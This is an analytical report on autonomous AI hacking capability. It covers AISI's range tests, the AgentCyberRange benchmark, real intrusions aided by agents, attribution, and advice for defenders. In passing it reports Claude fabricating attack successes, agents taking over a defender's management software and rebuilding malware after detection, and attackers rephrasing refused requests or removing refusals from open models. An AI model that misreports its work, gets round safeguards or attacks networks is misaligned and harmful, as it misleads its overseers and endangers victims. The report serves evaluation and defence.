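AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, made ten attempts at The Last Ones. It completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

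Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average to 22 steps, about two thirds of the attack. Its ten runs total 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or just under 18 each. In those seven runs, Mythos Preview got on average only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did across all its runs, so most of its lead came from the three complete runs.

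A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but no complete runs. Which score matters more depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who finds the customer database halfway through the chain can stop there. An extortionist who wants control of the whole network needs the remaining steps too, but may be able to try more than once. With a success rate of 30 percent, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83 percent of the time. Attempts on a real network would not be independent, though, because the first failure might alert the victim.

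The share of complete runs can also rise suddenly. If a model had a 96 percent chance of getting through each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all of them in about 27 percent of runs. At 99 percent per step, it would do so in about 72 percent. Real agents can retry and real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability can look like a large gain in ability.

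Ten runs are also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so a difference of one or two complete runs is too small to rank two models reliably.

### The first complete attacks

AISI had described the range, The Last Ones, in an earlier study of multi-step attacks. AISI compares models on it going back to OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. No model before Mythos Preview reached the end, so AISI could measure the earlier models' progress only by how many steps they completed. The comparison is slightly unfair to the oldest models, which had a tenth of the token budget that later models had.

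From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control industrial equipment (operational technology). The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

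In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, since no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

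AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using narrower tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. By May the trend was hard to measure because Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

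### AgentCyberRange

In June 2026 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released a test that other researchers can download and repeat. Their paper, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), divides an intrusion into two parts. "Web exploitation" covers finding and exploiting flaws in a website, a common way to gain initial access. "Post-exploitation" covers what an intruder does next, including privilege escalation and lateral movement.

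The first part uses 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Of these, 18 were zero-days, 56 were publicly known and the researchers added the other 36. The second part uses eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines belong to an attack chain. The rest are decoys, because most machines in a real network are of no use to an intruder. Some networks have antivirus software, honeypots (machines set up to attract and expose intruders) or an AI agent that plays a defender and reacts to suspicious activity.

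Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and an agent program. An agent could take up to 150 actions per web task and 500 per network, with a limit of two hours. An agent earned points only when there was evidence on the target that the attack had worked, so invented successes, like those Claude reported in the GTG-1002 campaign, earned none.

The table gives the average share of tasks that each combination solved over three runs, starting from nothing more than an address.

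| Model and agent program | Web exploitation | Post-exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The post-exploitation score for Opus 4.7 leaves out 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

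An intruder needs only one usable flaw per website, so a web score of 16 percent understates the risk. Over its three runs, GPT-5.5 found at least one listed flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. This doesn't amount to 12 break-ins, because not every flaw gives an intruder a foothold. The agents also found flaws that earned no points because they were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

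Repeating an attack helped here too. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7 percent of the post-exploitation tasks in an average run, but solved 43.9 percent at least once across three runs. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks but never got past the first machine in others.

The researchers then told the agents where the weaknesses were, but more than half of GPT-5.5's attacks still failed. It exploited 33.0 percent of website flaws when it was told which pages had them and of what type. It solved 46.3 percent of the tasks when it was given a network's layout and specific weaknesses.

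Liu and colleagues fairly concluded from their results that current systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", but that conclusion is out of date. Less than six months later, AISI reported that two newer models had not failed in any completed run against a network with stronger security than its first ranges.

The limits on the agents may also have lowered the June scores. The fastest successful attack in AISI's December test took more than five hours, so it would have failed under a two-hour limit. But the average GPT-5.5 run in a network lasted only 85 minutes, so time cannot have been the only obstacle. The two tests use different networks, and the December result doesn't show what the newer models would score on AgentCyberRange.

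### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's first test in which nobody had planted a way to break in. The test simulates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it over five months and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

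The testers built an attack route into The Last Ones, so they knew one existed. Zero Energy tested whether a model could find a route in a network that experts had already examined for security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Because Zero Energy has no planned route, there is no fixed list of steps to count, and the share of successful runs is the more useful score.

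OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs, and a fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped.

Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten. Even allowing for some luck, they imply a true success rate of at least about 74 percent under the same conditions.

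| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
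| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for the earlier model. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

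The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. This struck AISI, which had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before. Critics of the GTG-1002 report had stressed that Claude used only old techniques and public tools, a criticism that would be harder to make of the Astra models.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities "Critical", its highest level, if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly on the first criterion.

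### A head start, no defenders and no safeguards

Because AISI made a mistake in setting up Zero Energy, the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though still no login details. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

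The mistake alone does not explain the success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded. The Last Ones also started from inside the network, so comparing the two ranges on what happens after a break-in is still reasonable. Real attackers also often already have a foothold. Vapor Panda's operator, for instance, gave the ARTEX agents keys from old leaks. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

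The lack of human defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them, so the models could act conspicuously for 15 hours without anyone intervening. A competent team might have locked them out much sooner. However, some companies have nobody watching at night, and the fastest real intrusions have reached valuable data or accounts within minutes or a few hours.

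The test was also harder because the models had no internet access and could not look up anything new. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI says its results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' abilities, but not for their chances against a company that is watching for intrusions.

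AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusal rate is hard to convert into a chance of completing an intrusion. An agent needs many answers in a row, and any of them may be a refusal, but an attacker can rephrase a refused request.

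There is some evidence that the skills carry over to systems not built as tests. In a separate experiment, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The engineers could follow the attack once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A company could also use a model this way to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

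### Where agents used to stall, and what is still hard

Weaker agents often got stuck in the middle of an attack. In AISI's July test on The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI cautions that the step count does not show whether a model lacked a particular skill or could no longer manage such a long operation.

In AgentCyberRange, the agents' main problem on websites was reconnaissance, because they tended to stay on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those that were six away.

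Inside the networks, agents spent a lot of effort on machines with no weakness. After taking over a machine, they often failed to search it thoroughly for passwords and internal information that would have led them to the next one. They sometimes found it easier to exploit a flaw than to collect information and move on to other machines, the stages where an experienced tester gains most.

The Astra models must have overcome much of this, at least in Zero Energy, where they had to find a route with no guarantee that one existed. Long operations were no longer the problem they had been for Opus 4.6.

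AI agents have improved much less at hiding from defences than at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short tasks. Scores rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion.

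The agents in AgentCyberRange had a similar weakness. When antivirus software removed a program, they could change it and regain their foothold, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the victims' records. The FBI also describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. AISI considers Zero Energy good evidence that the model can attack a hardened network, but the two probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but evidently had a way through that its designers and reviewers had overlooked. Many well-run companies are likely to be in the same position.

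There is little evidence on how well current AI agents can gain initial access from the open internet. AISI's older ranges did not include this step, and Zero Energy accidentally skipped most of it. AgentCyberRange tested it, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

### The cheaper models in real attacks

Attackers have mostly used weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy. One of the combinations tested in AgentCyberRange, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also the one Hunt.io found in the intrusions into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. It exploited 8.2 percent of the website flaws in the test. On The Last Ones, AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had not been among the best models at hacking.

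A low score on a range is weak evidence that a model is safe to make available, because someone who directs the model and picks easy targets can still do damage with it. A range test measures whether an agent can get through one particular network by itself, while most real attackers only need to get into one of many networks, with as much human help as they like. The attackers in the Thai case got in through SQL injection, and they had many other organisations to try.

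DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with it, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus. At those rates, the 1.4 billion tokens that ARTEX's planning agents read during one of Vapor Panda's intrusions would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Opus. DeepSeek's low cost probably reflects the discounts that AI companies give for text a model has already processed, which agents often reread.

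DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Their developers cannot monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and users can often remove a model's tendency to refuse. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

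Another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, came out the same month. UK AISI's joint study with the American government's testing centre, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the best models on The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to trouble keeping a long operation coherent and adapting to setbacks than to a lack of security knowledge. Attackers can partly compensate by stepping in when the agent goes wrong.

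The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with the closed models of June. Moonshot AI released it in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed Zero Energy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

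On a range named Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both models succeeded against defences that The Last Ones did not have. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) lists antivirus software on every machine, signed network traffic and no weak login methods. The ten attempts were all on the same simulated network, although a subheading in the article reads "three of ten networks breached".

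Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If failed runs cost about as much, an attacker with the same success rate would pay roughly $140 for each complete break-in, far less than the ransoms criminals demand.

AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released and got no refusals. The common objection that AISI tests models without safeguards is therefore much weaker for open models, because attackers can use them under nearly the same conditions.

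AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. If it stays at four to seven months, an open model should match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. That estimate is extrapolated from a few models, and the step from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Astra may take longer, since Kimi never completed Zero Energy, which Astra completed on every attempt. Attackers also don't have to wait for an open model if they can get past a closed model's safeguards.

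## How the misuse is detected, attributed and reported

An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards still leaves a record of every request with the model's developer, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model does not. Evidence therefore comes not only from AI companies but also from investigators who examine victims' networks, researchers who find attackers' servers, companies that scan the internet, and governments.

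### What AI companies see

An AI company knows which account sent a request and can read the conversation. Conversations with agents are especially revealing because the program that connects the model to the attack tools sends the result of each step back to the model. The company therefore receives much of what the victim's systems returned, as well as what the hacker asked for.

An AI provider can sometimes see hackers preparing for attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the China-linked group APT27 using Gemini to develop software for managing a fleet of devices. The software supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, and sent traffic through three relays. An ordinary VPN usually has one relay, so Google concluded that the group was probably building a network to hide where its attacks came from. An investigator in a victim's network would at most have seen the finished relays.

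No company can read all its conversations, so it relies on classifiers, which a cover story like APT31's can mislead.

The account a hacker uses may also belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking "hacktivist", a hacker with political aims, who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to sign in to an AI service. The hacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Banning one of those accounts would have cut off the theft victim and left the hacker with the other keys. Anthropic discovered the campaign anyway, presumably from the requests themselves.

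An AI company loses sight of an operation once the work no longer involves its model. Anthropic acknowledges that its visibility into a propaganda campaign "ends once it's live". In an intrusion, a finished script can run for weeks without another request to the model, and the attacker can sell the stolen data without using the model.

AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber cases, but this is weak evidence of how most attackers use Claude.

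### When attackers run the model themselves

If hackers run a model on their own machines, the agent's requests never reach an AI company. Investigators can read the conversations only if the hackers saved them and then lost control of the files. Part of exploit_agent ran this way, and Google learned of it from an exposed server.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many attackers rent access to open-weight models rather than run them on their own machines. The company that hosts the model could then watch for misuse. In the published cases involving DeepSeek's models, however, the evidence came from the attackers' own files rather than from DeepSeek, and it is unknown whether DeepSeek noticed anything.

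Resellers make it even harder to tell which model an attacker used. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. A hacker who bought this service would have thought they were using Claude, so even an attacker's own notes can name the wrong model.

### Victims' networks, exposed servers and scans

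Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after an attack, can work out which machines the intruder reached and often what data left the network. They provide the best evidence of harm, but usually see little of what happened on the attacker's side. In the internet provider case, for example, Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. Responders also miss any attack the victim never notices.

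Exposed servers supplied most of the evidence about the FortiGate campaign, SecFlow, the October operation against Japanese organisations and exploit_agent. Such a server may hold the instructions given to the agents, the agents' results and the stolen data, which lets investigators connect the AI to the theft.

Researchers learn most about careless attackers. Anthropic describes a criminal called frkoo who revealed the address of a server, several access codes and the password for a proxy. Disciplined spy agencies probably make fewer such mistakes, so they are likely to be underrepresented in the documented cases. Agents can also make these mistakes, as when knaithe's agent exposed its own working directory.

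Internet scans can count attack consoles but not the people using them, so they are more useful for following up a suspicion. For example, Team Cymru looked up an IP address that AWS had already linked to the FortiGate attacks.

Governments receive reports from many victims and can combine them with secret intelligence, so they are best placed to notice a trend across industries. But they publish little of what they know. In its December warning, the FBI did not say how many incidents there had been or which agencies the attackers had targeted. It also announced no arrests or charges, according to Skinner.

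Two observers of the same operation can give a fuller account of it than one. In July 2026, Microsoft described a campaign it called CaptiveCrunch, in which hackers used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had used this method. The group's use of Claude also showed Anthropic that AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt the malware when it was detected. A victim would have seen only a new version of the malware.

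### Signs that a model was at work

Analysts who can't see the attacker's conversations with the AI have to infer from the attack that AI was involved. The signs the FBI lists are fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the immediate use of newly discovered logins. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also found that the agents searched exhaustively and were noisy.

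A sign of AI use is stronger evidence if it rarely appears in attacks without AI. Parallel activity, like speed, is weak evidence, because a script can attack a thousand machines at once and a large team can work on several. Retries adjusted to the specific error, like those at the internet provider, are better evidence.

Analysts can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that speed, parallel activity and noise were each four times as common in agent attacks as in other attacks. If the three signs were independent, seeing all of them would multiply the odds of an agent's involvement by 64. But an ordinary scanning script tends to produce all three together, so the correct factor may be little more than four.

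The FBI warns that attackers' programs may identify themselves to websites with reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". These labels may come from the cover story about authorised testing, but a real tester might use the same words, and anyone can change them.

Code can contain better clues that a language model wrote it. Google examined CANFAIL, malware that hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. It contained a lot of useless code, probably to hide what the program did, along with comments pointing out which parts were unused. A human programmer trying to hide something would be unlikely to label the unused code, but a language model asked for useless code might well do so. Another program, LONGSTREAM, contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

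### The zero-day with an invented severity score

In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group used clues of this kind to conclude that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for administering computer systems through a website. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login step. Several prominent criminal hackers were planning to use it together in a mass attack. Google worked with the program's maker to fix the flaw and believes this may have prevented the attack.

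The criminals' script had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a tidy, textbook style. It also gave the flaw a severity score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists use to rate flaws from 0 to 10. They usually publish the score once a flaw is known. This flaw was still secret, so it had no published score, and Google describes the script's score as hallucinated.

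A language model trained on many public scripts with such scores could easily add one to a new script. A criminal has little reason to add one, but could have calculated it using the public scoring method or copied the layout of an older script. Together, the invented score, teaching comments and textbook style make it very likely that a model wrote at least much of the script.

It is less clear whether AI helped find the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that a model supported both the discovery of the flaw and the writing of the attack code, but comments in a script are evidence only of whether a model wrote it. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

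Google also cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI helped find it. The program's developer had made an exception that contradicted the rule about the second login step. Conventional testing tools tend to miss such contradictions because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Google says the best language models are good at spotting them because they can work out what the developer intended. Experienced human reviewers can do this too. The argument makes AI's help with the discovery plausible, perhaps probable, but the evidence is weaker than for the script.

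Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini. It does not name another model, and style alone would be a poor basis for identifying one.

Evidence from code will probably become less useful as attackers learn to remove it. In some of the propaganda campaigns that Anthropic reported, users asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing. Hackers can just as easily ask for code without comments. Investigators can therefore treat an invented severity score as good evidence of AI, but they can infer almost nothing from its absence.

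### Connecting an attack to a state

After establishing that AI was used in an attack, analysts still have to work out who used it. They look at clues such as servers, targets and language, and they compare techniques, assuming that a group does not easily change its habits.

AI weakens some of this evidence. Anthropic writes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because individuals can now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. This seems right for the volume and variety of tools, but it is less true of old stolen material like Vapor Panda's.

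Conversations with a model can also provide evidence about an intruder that investigators could rarely get from the victim's network. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, a group that targeted about fifty organisations, to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. It identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

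Knowing who the hackers were did not establish whom they worked for. The group searched for weaknesses in foreign governments' networks and collected material on foreign armed forces, which suggests espionage for the state. But according to Anthropic, the hackers focused their hands-on work on victims inside China. They may have been contractors, aspiring contractors or students building a reputation, and some may have been more than one of these.

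The evidence for a state connection is stronger for GTG-20006. Its targets included Ukrainian officials, European military intelligence and makers of drone parts, all of obvious interest to Russia. Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft uses that name for a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

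#### Agents that imitate known groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued in *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026) that AI undermines attribution by technique altogether. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a capable, usually state-backed group.) They told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The instructions came from each group's page in MITRE ATT&CK. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation, while another AI agent defended them.

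The agents broke into the company network in all ten attempts. Between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used in these attempts also appeared in the ATT&CK profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that someone could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

The test is partly circular, because the researchers scored the agents against the same profiles that supplied their instructions. A high score shows that an agent can follow a description, but not that it would fool an analyst. The experiment measured success, matching techniques and stealth, not analysts' judgements.

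The percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If an agent uses 20 techniques and 14 are in the profile of the group it is imitating, the match is 70 percent. But many groups use the same common techniques, such as stealing passwords and scanning networks. If 12 of the 20 were also in another group's profile, the same attack would match that group at 60 percent, and an analyst would have little reason to blame either group.

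If agents given different groups' profiles behave alike, analysts cannot tell the people behind them apart. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defender's own management software and used it to control machines, although no group's profile told them to. This behavior apparently came from the model and the situation rather than from the assigned group, so it is a better reason to doubt attribution by technique than the 55 to 80 percent figure.

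Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity and built the agents in the experiment, so they have an interest in making the agents look capable. They also acknowledge that shared hacking tools complicated attribution before AI. Good attributions seldom rest on techniques alone, and copying a group's methods does not give an agent access to the group's servers, private malware or old stolen passwords. It is sensible for analysts to give techniques less weight, especially in cases like the seven intrusions that Microsoft connected by similar habits.

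### How the main publishers report

Readers of these reports depend heavily on what each publisher chooses to disclose. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The latest covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. An address that an attacker used in December may be of little use by September, though the company says it passed intelligence to authorities and partners where appropriate.

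Anthropic has published more technical traces since critics complained that the GTG-1002 report contained none. The September report lists attackers' internet addresses, domains and the places where they stored stolen data. It describes the stages of the attacks in Anthropic's own terms and does not map each case to ATT&CK. The company banned accounts and also worked with one criminal network's victims to repair the damage.

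The report also appeared at a convenient time for Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The report says that the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more advanced Fable and Mythos models and credits Mythos's safeguards, which is good publicity for its newest products. This finding may well be true, but it depends on what Anthropic could detect. The report also includes plenty of unflattering material, including accounts of attackers who used Claude at almost every stage of an intrusion.

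OpenAI has reported on misuse since February 2024, when it and Microsoft jointly described how five state-linked groups had used its models. The companies combined what OpenAI could see of the accounts with Microsoft's knowledge of hacking groups. Microsoft tracked the groups, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft also proposed adding attackers' uses of language models to MITRE's catalogues. The groups mostly asked for research, translation and help with code, so there was much less autonomy to measure.

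Google published reports on AI misuse in February, May, September and November 2026, which makes it easier to follow changes in its judgement. Google disables accounts and, as it did with the zero-day, contacts the makers of vulnerable software. It also sells protection, and the page where Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published their ARTEX advice in October links to Mandiant's sales team.

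Microsoft usually publishes individual cases when it has them. Its report on the internet provider was unusually careful about the limits of its evidence. But Microsoft sells both security software and the cloud services that Storm-0940 attacked, so its accounts of such intrusions are partly about its own products.

The FBI publishes to warn the public, and did so on 13 November and 5 December 2026. Its November alert has the most detailed ATT&CK mapping of any of these publishers' reports on agent attacks, listing dozens of techniques by stage. A security team can compare such a list with what its own systems can detect.

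*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the December warning lists 102 internet addresses. The FBI advises organisations to check an address before blocking it, because attackers rent servers for a short time and the next customer may be harmless. These short rentals limit the value of any published list of addresses, including Anthropic's.

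The FBI's warnings are a useful check on the companies because the FBI has nothing to sell. But the November alert drew largely on companies' research, so a figure that appears in a company report, an FBI alert and ten news articles may still come from only one source.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that it named ARTEX as the framework receiving the most attention and also named five others. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them, but that the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. Attackers could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

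This was a stronger statement than the NCSC had made three weeks earlier. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was already helping software makers find and fix far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation.

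The two statements may be about different things. Agents that mainly use old passwords and forgotten systems can increase the number of attacks without increasing exploitation of newly discovered flaws. Victims' reports from September and October may also have reached the agency late. Between the two statements, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), was already calling fast, unsophisticated attacks by agents "the new normal" in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, and warned that organisations without good discipline risked being overwhelmed.

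Data breaches in Japan seemed to fit the same pattern, but a rise in reported breaches is weak evidence of what caused them. It is better evidence that more attacks succeeded, or at least that more were discovered. The Record reported a breach at McDonald's Japan on the day of the NCSC's statement, after many other Japanese organisations had announced leaks that autumn. Organisations rarely say whether an agent was responsible when they announce a breach, and the role of AI varied considerably across Trend Micro's three cases.

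On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police and other critical services around the world since at least October. Its November alert had already dated the misuse of ARTEX to August, so the October date refers to the campaigns against these sectors, not to the start of attacks with agents. The FBI may also have needed time to recognise the campaigns.

Together, these statements make a real increase likely, because two governments with access to many victims' reports described it independently of any product. Its size is uncertain because neither government has published a count, and part of the rise may reflect victims recognizing the attacks more often. Before ARTEX became notorious, a victim who found "artex" in its records would not have known what it meant.

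The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, calls a fundamental change in hostile actors' goals unlikely. The autumn cases are consistent with this, since the attackers still wanted secrets, money or access they could use later.

### What defenders should do, and whether it works

The NCSC's main advice is to carry out familiar security measures properly and faster. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after two AI models had solved the Zero Energy range, the agency told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. An organisation first needs to know which systems it has, which is difficult when departments set up their own.

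The FBI puts more emphasis on automatic responses. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026), it recommends giving programs access codes that expire quickly and open only what the programs need, limiting how many requests a system accepts, and letting software cut off compromised accounts and machines without waiting for a person. Companies should still require human approval before their own AI tools take sensitive actions, such as making payments, because an intruder might manipulate those tools.

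CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* reports that the FBI wants organisations to reconsider which flaws they fix first. Many now start with those that have the highest severity scores, which leaves gaps if an agent can combine several minor flaws.

Anthropic recommends protecting AI keys as carefully as the passwords to a company's most important systems, and buying access only through authorised sellers. Following this advice also protects others, because hackers use stolen keys to attack them.

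The best evidence for basic precautions comes from attacks that failed. The FortiGate attacker gave up on well-protected networks, UAT-10147 succeeded only with flaws that already had fixes, and security software blocked some of ARTEX's attempts to reach central servers. The NCSC says good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is an expert judgement, not a trial result, but it has some force because the NCSC's investigations would probably have revealed if well-run organisations were falling victim as often as careless ones.

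A product that recognises only known files gives less protection against groups like GTG-20006, whose agents rebuild malware after it is detected. Noise may also become a less reliable warning, because the NCSC cautions that future frameworks might be quieter.

Automatic responses make sense because some intruders reach important data quickly, but a false alarm might shut down a hospital's booking system, and an attacker who understands the rules could trigger one on purpose. Hurried updates can also break working software. Organisations can reduce these risks by testing the measures first and starting with accounts and machines they can do without for an hour.

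Evidence for AI defenders is mixed. Google's Hultquist said security teams would have to adopt them, but David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. In earlier experiments by Balassone and colleagues, AI defenders lowered attackers' success rates by 0 to 55 percent. In the June study, an AI defender with a 30-minute head start failed to save the company network in any of ten attempts.

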